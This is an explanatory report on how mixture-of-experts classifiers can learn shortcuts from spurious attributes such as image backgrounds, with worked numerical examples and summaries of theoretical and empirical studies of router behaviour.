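# Shortcut learning and spurious attributes in mixture-of-experts classifiers

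## What are shortcuts, spurious attributes and mixtures of experts?

Shortcut learning occurs when a trained classifier gets its answers right by means of a cue that only happens to accompany the right answer. The standard example is Waterbirds, a collection of 11,788 composite photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) put together for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photograph collection, pasted them onto scenes from another, and set the task of telling waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (every other species). In the training images they put 95% of the waterbirds in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. In the test images each kind of bird appears equally often against both. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), which presents a method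 for finding such groups automatically, lists the counts:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 |

The type of bird is the label, y. The background is a *spurious attribute*, a, which correlates with the label in training but does not determine it. The bird's appearance is the *causal feature*, which determines the label and keeps its relation to it when the data change. Many papers call it the core or invariant feature. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) codes both y and a as +1 or −1, so the *majority groups* are the examples with a = y and the *minority groups* are those with a = −y. The *correlation strength*, ρ, is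 the probability that the spurious attribute agrees with the label in the training data. For Waterbirds it is (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795, or 0.95. A rule that uses only the background ("water, so waterbird") is right on 95% of the training images but only half of the test images.

A single ρ describes Waterbirds well because both kinds of bird match their backgrounds equally often, but it describes some other data sets badly. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious attribute. In its training images, 94% of blond people are women, while non-blond people divide almost evenly between women and men. The counts in *ExMap* give a ρ of only 0.55. Yet only 1,387 of the 162,770 portraits show blond men, so a classifier can fail on this group without much effect on its average accuracy.

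Ordinary training, known as *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), does little to prevent such failures. It chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where the loss ℓ measures how bad each prediction is. The formula does not include the attribute a, and it gives every image the same weight. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training set, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still reach 98.8% training accuracy.

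For this reason researchers report more than one kind of accuracy. *In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data, and *out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on test data from a different one, for instance with ρ lowered to 0.5. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where the classifier does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues measured the gap between average and worst-group accuracy in a ResNet50, a standard image network without experts or a gate. After ERM training, it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, but on the test set it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Because the test set is balanced, they weighted each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training set, so the 97.3% average represents in-distribution accuracy. A plain average over the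 test images would be lower.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when an incidental correlation changes. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used the term to group failures that researchers had studied separately, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face). They sort decision rules by how far the rules generalise. Many rules fail on the training data itself. Others fit the training data but fail on new data from the same distribution, which is overfitting. Shortcuts and the intended solution both pass these two tests, and only an out-of-distribution test can separate them.

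Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Three rules solve this task: go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A small fully connected network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer matched the category. Nothing in the training data favoured shape over position. Waterbirds is less extreme, because its 240 minority images contradict the background rule.

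Which properties count as spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that uses Waterbirds as its running example, defines a correlation as spurious when it links the target to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's features spurious. The survey traces spurious correlations to two origins. Some are world-induced, as when waterbirds spend more time on water. Others are sampling-induced, meaning they come from how the data was collected, as when a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of waterbirds.

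The survey's taxonomy then sorts methods for detecting shortcuts into four kinds, according to whether they examine a model's performance, its response to altered inputs, explanations of its outputs, or causal relations in the data. It sorts mitigation methods by whether they act on the data set, on the model, or at the time of prediction. An earlier survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), requires a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. But *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, as with the stars and moons, where position always predicted the category.

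### What "causal" means in this literature

Most papers do not establish all that the term "causal feature" implies. On a common strict definition, X causes Y if intervening to change X also changes Y. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, began with a close reading of 65 papers and found very few that relied on causal theory or formal causal definitions. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would generalise, whether a human would use it, or whether it would do harm.

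In work on shortcuts, "causal" usually means "stable across distributions". A prominent source of this usage is *Invariant Risk Minimization*, in which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed training on data from several environments and keeping the correlations that hold in all of them. *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors* (2021) explicitly treats invariance as a statistically easier proxy for causal relevance.

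Stability is a weaker property than causation. Bell and Wang point out that a model could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night, because both depend on the phase of the moon, although neither causes the other. Effects can also be as useful as causes for prediction. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) discusses a case in which a symptom keeps its relation to the target across domains and can improve the prediction. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) shows that invariance, causality and out-of-distribution generalisation are equivalent in certain circumstances, though in general they can differ.

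In Waterbirds, a bird's species determines both its appearance and its label, which is assigned from a list of species. The bird's pixels therefore do not cause the label, so the dataset does not meet the strict definition. But the pixels predict the label reliably against any background, which is enough for studying shortcuts.

### Mixtures of experts

A *mixture of experts* divides the work of a model among several sub-networks, the *experts*, and adds a *gate*, also called a *router*, which computes how much each expert counts for a given input. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, write the output for an input x essentially as

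F(x) = Σₘ πₘ(x) fₘ(x),

where fₘ(x) is the output of expert m and πₘ(x) is its weight. The gate first computes a score hₘ(x) for each expert, generally a linear function of the input. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

πₘ(x) = exp(hₘ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ(x)).

Suppose there are two experts and the gate gives them scores of 2 and 0 for a photograph. Their weights are then 0.88 and 0.12. A positive output means "waterbird". If the first expert outputs +1 and the second −2, the mixture outputs 0.88 − 0.24 = 0.64, so its answer is "waterbird".

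This is *soft routing*, in which every expert contributes to every answer. Under *top-k routing*, only the k experts with the highest scores run, which saves computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, discard all but the top k scores and then apply the softmax, so the remaining weights add up to one. Chen and colleagues apply the softmax to all the scores first, so the top expert in the example would keep its weight of 0.88. The order matters when k = 1, because if the softmax comes last, the one remaining weight is always exactly 1 and the gate receives no gradient from the classification loss.

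According to *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), early mixtures learned by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning examples to experts and refitting the model to those assignments. In modern mixtures, gradient descent trains the gate and the experts together on a single loss. Under soft routing, differentiating the mixture equation for F with respect to fₘ gives πₘ, so an expert learns from an input in proportion to the weight the gate gives that expert. Differentiating with respect to hₘ gives πₘ(fₘ − F), so training raises an expert's score on an input when that expert's output would move the mixture's output towards the right answer.

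Neither derivative specifies which property of the input the gate should respond to. The gate may sort photographs by bird or by background, and it may even act as the classifier itself. If it relies on the background, a change in the correlation can cause *mis-routing*, which is sending an input to an expert that was not trained for inputs of its kind.

Joint training can also be unstable. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the gate tends to settle on the same few experts, because favoured experts train faster and the gate then favours them even more. To counter this, designers use *load balancing*. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the experts' total gate weights over a batch of examples become more unequal. A common later form, which appears in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), is n Σᵢ qᵢpᵢ for n experts, where qᵢ is the share of inputs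 that go to expert i and pᵢ is that expert's average gate weight. With four experts, the penalty is 1 when the load is even and 4 when one expert receives everything. A newer alternative drops the penalty and adds a bias to each expert's score before the top-k selection, lowering the bias for overloaded experts and raising it for underloaded ones.

Load balancing controls how many inputs each expert receives, but not which ones. If a gate with two experts sorted the Waterbirds training images by background, the split would be 74% to 26%, compared with 77% to 23% if it sorted them by bird type. A penalty on uneven loads differs little between these two splits.

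The name "mixture of experts" covers two rather different designs. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the classic form in *Adaptive mixtures of local experts* (1991). In this form, the mixture is the whole model and the gate makes one decision for the whole input. Chen and colleagues keep the single decision but use a sparse top-1 gate, which adds up its scores over all the patches of an input and then picks one expert.

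Shazeer and colleagues instead placed a sparse mixture, with up to thousands of experts, as a layer inside a larger language network, where the gate chooses experts anew at each position in the text. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use sparse layers of this kind. They process their input as tokens, which are pieces of text or, in image models, patches of a picture. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes the standard layer as one in which parallel experts replace the usual feed-forward network and the router picks the top k experts for each token.

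A classic top-1 gate sends a whole photograph of a duck on a lake to one expert, so it can sort pictures by background. A router that works patch by patch can send the water to one expert and the duck to another, and can choose again at every mixture layer. A result about gates that sort whole pictures therefore may not hold for sparse layers in transformers.

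## How can gating on a spurious attribute make a classifier neglect the causal feature?

A gate that sorts inputs by a spurious attribute changes the problem each expert has to solve. If one expert receives every photograph with water in the background, most of its birds are waterbirds, and it can score well by predicting "waterbird" almost every time. A small example constructed for this report shows how large this effect can be, using exact figures that are calculated rather than measured on a trained network.

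Let the label y and the spurious attribute a each be +1 or −1, with both values equally likely, and let them agree with probability ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds. The causal feature z_c follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1, whatever the value of a. Because the two classes overlap, a rule that predicts +1 when z_c is positive and −1 otherwise is right 84.1% of the time, regardless of how strongly a and y are correlated.

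The classifier has two experts and a top-1 gate. The gate detects the attribute a without error and sends every input with a = +1 to expert A and those with a = −1 to expert B. The mixture's accuracy then depends on whether and how the experts use z_c.

### Constant, optimal and corrected experts

Suppose the experts ignore z_c, so that A always outputs +1 and B always outputs −1. The mixture then outputs a, so the gate alone determines the label. Accuracy equals the probability that a agrees with y, which is 95% in distribution, 50% on test data where a and y are uncorrelated, and 5% on test data where the correlation is reversed.

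Now let each expert make the best possible use of z_c on the inputs it receives. Among the inputs that reach A, those with y = +1 outnumber those with y = −1 by 19 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that y is +1 are the log of this ratio plus the evidence from z_c, which for these two normal distributions comes to 2z_c:

log-odds = ln 19 + 2z_c.

Expert A should therefore predict +1 whenever z_c exceeds −ln(19)/2 = −1.47. This threshold is below −1, the mean of z_c when y = −1. When y = +1, A is wrong only if z_c falls more than 2.47 standard deviations below its mean, so it is right 99.3% of the time. When y = −1, A is right only if z_c falls at least 0.47 standard deviations below its mean, which happens 31.8% of the time. B is the mirror image of A. The mixture's accuracy is the average of 99.3% and 31.8%, weighted by the shares of the majority and minority groups in the test data.

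These optimal experts use the causal feature, but on the training distribution their predictions differ from those based on the attribute alone for only 2.2% of inputs.

Another pair of experts corrects for the class ratio. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives the general form of this correction and proves that, when each input has one definite attribute value, subtracting ln P(y, a), the log of the group's share of the data, from the ordinary score for each class gives the highest average accuracy over the groups. In the example, 47.5% of inputs have y = +1 and a = +1, while 2.5% have y = −1 and a = +1. The logs of these shares differ by ln 19, so the subtraction cancels the class ratio and moves A's threshold to zero. B's threshold also moves to zero, and the mixture classifies 84.1% of inputs correctly in every group.

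| Experts | Majority groups | Minority groups | In distribution (ρ = 0.95) | Uncorrelated (0.5) | Reversed (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| Optimal on their own inputs | 99.3% | 31.8% | 96.0% | 65.6% | 35.2% |
| Corrected for class ratio | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

In-distribution accuracy is a poor guide to which experts a mixture has, since perfect use of z_c raises it by only one percentage point over experts that ignore z_c. The correction lowers in-distribution accuracy by almost twelve points, so ordinary training, which optimizes for the training distribution, moves the classifier away from the corrected rule. The corrected experts are more accurate than the optimal ones only when a and y agree on fewer than about 77% of test inputs.

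### The class ratio does the harm

All three rows of the table use the same gate, so sorting by the attribute a cannot by itself explain the failures. This is clearer in the next table, which varies ρ but keeps the same gate and z_c, with experts that are optimal for whatever ratio they receive.

| ρ in training | Class ratio in each expert | In distribution | Minority groups | Uncorrelated test data |
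|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 87.3% | 67.4% | 80.7% |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 93.0% | 46.1% | 72.1% |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 96.0% | 31.8% | 65.6% |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 99.0% | 9.7% | 54.8% |

At ρ = 0.5 the gate still sorts every input by the attribute, but this doesn't reduce any group's accuracy. As ρ rises, each expert's threshold shifts further toward the rarer class among its inputs, so the expert misclassifies more of that class. At ρ = 0.99 the gate alone achieves 99% accuracy, and the causal feature adds only about 0.05 percentage points.

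The damage also depends on how well the causal feature separates the classes. If the two class means in the example were +3 and −3 instead of +1 and −1, experts with a 19 to 1 ratio would still classify 99.4% of the minority inputs correctly, because strong evidence outweighs the ratio. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) show the same effect in ordinary networks in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*. They trained fully connected networks on 30 data sets in which one class outnumbered the other, and most of the networks did badly on the rarer class. One of the exceptions was trained on the third most skewed data set, with a ratio of 110 to 1. The classes in that data set formed well-separated clusters, and the network learned both at the same rate.

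Nor does the failure require a mixture. Consider one undivided classifier that receives both a and z_c. Given the label, a and z_c are independent in the example, so their evidence simply adds up:

log-odds = a ln 19 + 2z_c.

This rule is expert A's formula when a = +1 and expert B's when a = −1. Given enough data, even a simple classifier like logistic regression would converge on it, with a weight of 2.94 on the attribute and 2 on the causal feature. It would score the same 96.0%, 65.6% and 35.2% as the mixture of optimal experts.

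Correcting for the ratio also helps ordinary networks in practice. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten object classes. They made the training images of five classes 95% colour and 5% greyscale, and did the reverse for the other five. They then trained a ResNet-18 to identify the object and colour mode jointly, and tested it on images where every class appeared equally often in both modes. When they added up the network's probabilities for each object across both colour modes, it classified 87.3% of the test images correctly. Accuracy rose to 90.3% when they first divided each probability by the training frequency of its combination of object and mode, the same correction as in the worked example. They did not retrain the network, so it had learned more about the objects than its uncorrected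 answers showed.

### What the mixture adds

If an optimal mixture and an optimal single classifier compute the same rule, any extra risk in the mixture must come from training, which may end far from the optimum.

One difference is that the gate can implement the whole shortcut. If the gate sorts inputs by a, an expert reaches 95% accuracy by giving every input the same answer, and networks tend to learn constant answers first. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found an early phase of training in which a network's output matches the overall label frequencies and does not depend on the input. They proved this for deep linear networks (networks without nonlinear units) that have bias terms, and observed it in convolutional image networks. Because the labels in the worked example are balanced, an undivided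 classifier in this phase scores only 50%, while an expert behind an attribute gate already scores 95%. Applying the result to experts is an inference, since Rubruck and colleagues did not study mixtures.

Research on class imbalance in ordinary networks suggests a similar effect. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, trained a network on two classes in a ratio of 60 to 1. Within the first pass through the data, its accuracy rose to 100% on the common class and fell to zero on the rare one. They attribute the fall to the gradient, which determines the direction in which training moves the parameters. The gradient is a sum over examples, so at first the common class dominates it roughly in proportion to its numbers. If the two classes pull the parameters in sufficiently opposed directions, each step that improves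 performance on the common class worsens it on the rare one. The rare class gains influence only after the common class's gradient has shrunk, and Francazi and colleagues expect this to take longer when the imbalance is greater.

Mustapha and colleagues saw the same initial fall to zero on most of their data sets. Their networks eventually fit the rare class in training but generalised poorly to new examples of it. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) analyses the process mathematically and finds that, under strong imbalance, training on all the data at first follows nearly the same path as training on the majority alone. An expert with a skewed class ratio should therefore begin as a constant expert and use the causal feature only later, if training lasts long enough.

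Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) assert in one line of *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* that routing in standard mixtures collapses to spurious shortcuts, but they offer no experiment to support this. Constant experts would not prove such a collapse, because the gate may itself use the causal feature. For example, if expert A always outputs +1, expert B always outputs −1, and the gate's score for A exceeds its score for B by a·ln 19 + 2z_c, then under soft routing the mixture computes exactly the rule of the optimal experts, even though only the gate uses the input. We therefore have to examine the gate and the experts together to determine whether a mixture neglects the causal feature.

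### Fewer examples for each expert

The experts in the worked example use the exact distribution of z_c, but real experts have to estimate it from the examples they receive, and a gate that sorts by the attribute gives each of them few examples of one class. In Waterbirds, an expert for land backgrounds would receive 62 landbirds for every waterbird, and an expert for water backgrounds would receive about 6 waterbirds for every landbird. The land expert would have to learn what waterbirds look like from only 56 examples, whereas an undivided network can use all 1,113.

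The absolute number of rare examples matters as well as the ratio. In experiments by Mustapha and colleagues, the early fall to zero did not occur on a protein data set with a ratio of 111 to 1 but more than 1,290 rare examples, although the network learned the rare class more slowly. It did occur on a smaller data set with a ratio of only 36 to 1 but seven rare examples.

Wang and colleagues ran what is probably the closest measured parallel to an attribute gate. They gave one ResNet-18 two separate output layers, one for colour images and one for greyscale images, and during training they updated only the layer that matched each image. Each layer thus received 4,750 images of each of five classes and 250 images of each of the other five, which is the 19 to 1 ratio of the worked example. On the balanced test data they obtained these results:

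| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network with one output layer | 88.5% |
| Only the output layer that matches the image, corrected for class ratio | 88.9% |
| Scores of both output layers added together | 92.0% |

An attribute gate with top-1 routing would use only the matching layer. Even with the correction, using only that layer barely improved on the ordinary network. In the worked example, the correction fixes the problem completely because each expert already has an accurate model of both classes. A layer with 250 examples of a class has no such model, and Wang and colleagues attribute its low score to a failure to combine information from the two kinds of image.

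Adding the scores restores what the other layer has learned and tends to cancel the skew. In the worked example, expert A's log-odds are 2z_c + ln 19 and expert B's are 2z_c − ln 19, so their sum is 4z_c and the threshold returns to zero without explicit correction.

The experiment does not fully test mixtures of experts, for two reasons. It had no learned gate, because Wang and colleagues supplied each image's colour mode during training. The two output layers also shared all the earlier layers, which could therefore learn from every image. Wang and colleagues expected separate networks to do poorly, because each would train on only a fraction of the data. A classic mixture, in which every expert is a complete network, has this problem. A sparse layer inside a larger network has it to a lesser degree, because the layers around it train on all the data.

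### How an early split reinforces itself

So far the gate has sorted perfectly by a from the start. In joint training it begins with roughly equal weights and has to acquire the split. Suppose that, by chance, it gives expert A a weight g on inputs with a = +1 and 1 − g on inputs with a = −1, while B gets the rest. An expert learns from each input in proportion to its weight, so the effective share of the label +1 in A's training is

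gρ + (1 − g)(1 − ρ).

With g = 0.5 this share is 50%, so training doesn't push A towards either answer. The share rises to 59% with g = 0.6, 86% with g = 0.9 and the full 95% with g = 1. A value of g slightly above 0.5 therefore biases A slightly towards +1. This bias makes A better than B on most inputs with a = +1, so training raises A's score on those inputs, which skews A's training data further and strengthens the bias. Chen and colleagues note the same difficulty in their theoretical analysis of mixtures, where experts may amplify a router's early mistake because they then learn from wrongly assigned data.

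A tilt towards the causal feature could grow in the same way, but it would raise training accuracy less. While the experts are still constant, a gate that splits inputs at z_c = 0 reaches 84.1% training accuracy, compared with 95% for a gate that splits them by a.

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, works out when this kind of feedback takes over. In the model, each of two experts has a score, which goes up when the router selects that expert and otherwise decays. With r for the strength of the reinforcement, γ for the rate of decay and T for the softmax temperature (a higher temperature makes the choice more even), the difference d between the two scores changes at the rate

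r tanh(d/2T) − γd.

If r is less than 2γT, the decay returns the experts to equal shares. If r is greater, equal shares are unstable, and a small initial asymmetry determines which expert dominates. With γ = T = 1 and r = 3, for example, the shares settle at about 93% and 7%. The same expert then stays dominant even if the original asymmetry is removed, until an opposing push exceeds a threshold.

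Kiselev's model describes imbalance in the total load on each expert and contains no spurious attribute. Load balancing counters that imbalance, but it doesn't stop the experts from dividing the inputs by attribute. In the worked example, experts A and B carry equal loads for every value of g, so the load-balancing penalty stays at its minimum even as the split by attribute goes from absent to complete.

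Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, explain why a router that has concentrated its weight on a few experts is slow to spread it out again. A small softmax weight changes slowly even when the gradient favours increasing it. They show that, with two experts and a steady advantage for the neglected one, its recovery time grows in inverse proportion to its starting weight. An expert with a weight of 0.1% on some kind of input thus needs roughly ten times as long to recover as one with a weight of 1%. But the concentration need not be permanent. In a simplified model where the experts' outputs can adjust freely towards a common target, they prove that every expert ends up with a positive weight as long as the experts keep learning, though the weights can stay lopsided for a long time first.

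### When it is right to gate on an attribute

A gate can usefully respond to an attribute that does not determine the label if the attribute shows which causal cue to use or how to interpret it. Chen and colleagues analyze data of this kind theoretically. Each input belongs to one of several clusters and contains a signal that identifies the cluster, the label signal for that cluster, and a decoy, which is another cluster's label signal with a random sign. Without identifying the cluster, a classifier cannot distinguish the label signal from the decoy. If the two are equally strong, no single expert of the type that Chen and colleagues consider can exceed 87.5% accuracy, but a mixture that routes by cluster can come close to 100%.

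Both labels are equally common in every cluster, so the cluster alone does not predict the label. Each expert therefore receives a balanced class ratio, as in the ρ = 0.5 row of the worked example, and the gate's routing provides no shortcut to the label.

Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast on photographs. On ordinary CIFAR-10, a mixture of four ResNet-18 experts did no better than a single ResNet-18 (95.3% against 95.5%). They then changed the task to detecting whether a photograph had been rotated by 30 degrees, and the mixture reached 92.6% against the single network's 88.2%. They regarded some of the object classes as clusters, since the kind of object does not determine whether the photograph is rotated.

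*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning (2017)* gives a starker example from fairness research, where the attribute is demographic group. One feature predicts the label perfectly in the majority group but predicts the opposite label in the minority group, so the classifier that is perfect for the majority is wrong about every member of the minority. Adding group membership as an input does not fix a linear classifier, because it can only shift the scores of everyone in a group by the same amount. Using a separate classifier for each group solves the problem.

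How much a split can gain depends on how far the best classifiers for the two groups differ. *To Split or Not to Split* (2020) compares the gain with this difference on public data sets, each with at least 8,000 examples per group so that a shortage of data would not distort the comparison. In the original worked example, the two experts differ only because of the class ratio. With the correction, both apply the same threshold to the same feature, so the split gains nothing and leaves each expert with only half of the data.

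Training a separate classifier for each group can also do more harm than good in practice. On CelebA, Wang and colleagues tested separate classifiers for men and women to recognise 34 facial attributes such as smiling. They measured mean average precision, weighted so that both genders counted equally. Using only the classifier for the person's own gender gave 73.8%, slightly worse than the 74.7% of a single classifier. Adding the two gender-specific classifiers' scores gave 76.3%. This always helped for attributes where more than 80% of the positive examples came from one gender, but with less skew, the loss of training examples could outweigh the benefit.

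The same attribute can both determine how to interpret the causal cue and correlate with the label. Suppose that z_c in the worked example has mean ay instead of y, so that its relation to the label flips with the attribute. The gate is then necessary, because expert A must treat a high z_c as evidence for +1 and expert B must treat it as evidence for −1. But at ρ = 0.95 each expert still receives 19 examples of one class for every example of the other. Optimal experts again score 99.3% on the majority groups and 31.8% on the minority groups, and they need the same correction to reach 84.1% on both.

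## What does a router learn to respond to?

A gate learns which property to sort its inputs by as it trains together with the experts. Researchers have proved how this happens in a few simplified models. For larger models, the evidence comes from measurements of trained models. None of the studies discussed below trained its models on data with a designated spurious attribute.

### Why a single expert fails on clustered data

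The most detailed account comes from the analysis of clustered data by Chen and colleagues. Each input is a collection of patches in no fixed order. For an input from cluster k, one of K clusters, the patches are:

- a label signal, yα·v_k, where y is the label (+1 or −1)
- a cluster signal, β·c_k
- a decoy from another cluster, εγ·v_k′, with a random sign ε
- random noise in all remaining patches.

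The vectors v and c all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and α, β and γ are random positive strengths. The label y and the sign ε are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

The 87.5% limit on a single expert applies to any function that scores each patch separately and adds up the scores, F(x) = Σ f(patch), if label signals and decoys have the same distribution of strengths. A simplified case with two clusters, all strengths equal to one and no noise shows where the limit comes from. An input from cluster 1 with label +1 can contain the patches v₁, −v₂ and c₁. An input from cluster 2 with label −1 can contain v₁, −v₂ and c₂. These inputs differ only in their cluster signal, so F can classify both correctly only if f(c₁) > f(c₂).

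When we reverse the signs of the two v patches, the input with c₁ has label −1 and the input with c₂ has label +1, which requires f(c₁) to be less than f(c₂). This condition and the earlier one cannot both hold, so F gets at least one of these four inputs wrong. Two clusters, two labels and two decoy signs make eight equally likely inputs, so F's error rate is at least one in eight.

This argument covers two-layer convolutional networks of any width and averages of such networks. Because it does not extend to deeper networks that combine patches before scoring them, the theorem does not show that mixtures outperform ordinary deep networks in general.

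A mixture avoids the contradiction because an expert that handles only cluster k needs to respond only to v_k. The decoy always comes from a different cluster, so within cluster k the sign of v_k always matches the label.

### How the experts diverge and the router follows

Chen and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this division of labour from a random start. Their experts are two-layer networks that cube the inner product of each filter w with each patch, and their gate is linear with top-1 routing. All gate weights start at zero, so a little random noise in the gate scores initially sends each input to a random expert, and every expert trains on a sample of all clusters.

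The experts nevertheless start to differ, because their random initial filters match some label vectors slightly better than others. Let s be the match between a filter and v_k. On an input from cluster k, the label patch adds (yαs)³ to the expert's output. Training increases the product of label and output, which here contains α³s³, so s grows at a rate proportional to s². If the rate is exactly s², a filter that starts at s = 0.10 reaches 1.0 at time 9. A filter that starts at 0.08 has reached only 0.29 by then, so the first filter's lead has grown from 25% to 250%.

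The other patches have no such effect on average. When v_k appears as a decoy, its contribution has the sign yε, which is positive as often as negative. The cluster signal's contribution has the sign y, which also averages to zero because both labels are equally common in every cluster. By the end of this exploration stage, each expert makes almost no errors on the cluster its initial filters happened to favour, but its error rate on every other cluster is still at least of order 1/K.

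The router changes little until then. Raising an expert's score helps on inputs where that expert's output has the same sign as the label, so each gate update adds up the patches of such inputs. The cluster signal c_k has the same sign in all of them and accumulates, while the label patch changes sign with y and cancels out. The router therefore learns to respond to c_k and ignore v_k.

In one simulation with four clusters and eight experts, the router at first sent about 2,000 of the 16,000 inputs to each expert. After training, four experts each received one entire cluster, the other four received nothing, and test accuracy was 100%.

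The cubing matters. If an expert simply adds up its matches without cubing them, s grows at a constant rate whatever its starting value, so no expert pulls ahead. In ten runs with decoys that could be stronger than the label signal, Chen and colleagues obtained these averages:

| Model | Test accuracy | Dispatch entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Single linear network | 68.7% | – |
| Single nonlinear network | 79.5% | – |
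| Mixture of linear experts | 93.0% | 1.30 |
| Mixture of nonlinear experts | 99.5% | 0.10 |

Dispatch entropy is zero if every expert receives inputs from only one cluster, and its maximum with four clusters is ln 4, or about 1.39. The linear mixture therefore hardly sorted inputs by cluster, yet it was far more accurate than a single linear network, so its gate must have helped in some other way.

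High accuracy is thus weak evidence about how a mixture divides inputs among its experts. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for statistical estimation. A fitted mixture can predict well overall without recovering the individual experts, because errors in the experts and in their weights can partly cancel. In the paper's error bound for a mixture of four experts, all active, halving the difference between the two most similar experts multiplies the possible error in the individual experts by 64 but leaves the bound on overall prediction error unchanged.

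### What happens when the cluster signal changes

Two changes to this model show how its router could cause shortcut failures. The results are calculated from the model, and Chen and colleagues do not consider either case.

The first change leaves the training data as they are but, at test time, replaces the cluster signal c_k with that of the decoy's cluster, c_k′. The router then sends the input to an expert for cluster k′. That expert responds to v_k′, whose sign ε is independent of the label, so accuracy is 50%. The input still contains the label signal, and another expert in the same mixture would classify the input correctly. If only a fraction q of the test inputs have the wrong cluster signal, accuracy is 1 − q/2.

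Altering the cluster signal in this way would reduce the mixture's accuracy from nearly 100% to 50%, but it would not affect a single linear network that ignores that signal. Such a network's output is αy + γε, which has the right sign whenever y and ε agree and in half of the remaining cases, so it is right 75% of the time. Chen and colleagues measured 74.8% for a single linear network when signal and decoy had the same range of strengths.

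In this first case, the cluster signal does not correlate with the label, so it is not a spurious attribute. The mixture depends instead on a correlation between the cluster signal and the vector that carries the label.

The second change assigns the label +1 to 95% of the inputs in half of the clusters, and the label −1 to 95% of the inputs in the other half. The cluster signal is now a spurious attribute with ρ = 0.95. A single network that scores patches separately can reach 95% accuracy from the cluster signal alone, so the 87.5% limit no longer holds.

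The experts' early training also changes, because the label now averages +0.9 or −0.9 within a cluster and the cluster signal's contribution no longer cancels. A filter's match with c_k grows in proportion to 0.9β³, and its match with v_k in proportion to α³. If α and β are equal, the label signal has a slight advantage. But in the simulations above, α ranged from 0.5 to 2 and β from 1 to 2, which gives average cubes of 2.66 and 3.75. The initial pull towards the cluster signal would then be 1.27 times the pull towards the label signal, and it would be stronger whenever ρ exceeded about 0.85. Some experts could then begin by learning the shortcut.

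This calculation covers only the start of training and does not determine whether the trained experts use v_k or only c_k. The router could be the same in both cases, but test data in which both labels are equally common in every cluster would distinguish them. The mixture's accuracy would stay near 100% if the experts use v_k and fall to 50% if they use only c_k.

### Do other proofs give the same order of events?

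*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) studies regression, where the target is a number instead of a class. Each cluster has its own mean, and the target depends on one feature that matters only in that cluster and another that all clusters share. The shared feature has a different weight in each cluster, and these weights sum to zero. For example, it may raise the target in one cluster and lower it equally in another.

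An undivided network trains on all clusters at once, so the clusters' gradients towards the shared feature cancel. For one family of such problems, Kawata and colleagues prove that the network's filters never align more than negligibly with the shared feature. A mixture can learn the feature because, once the router separates the clusters, each expert trains on data where the feature has a consistent effect.

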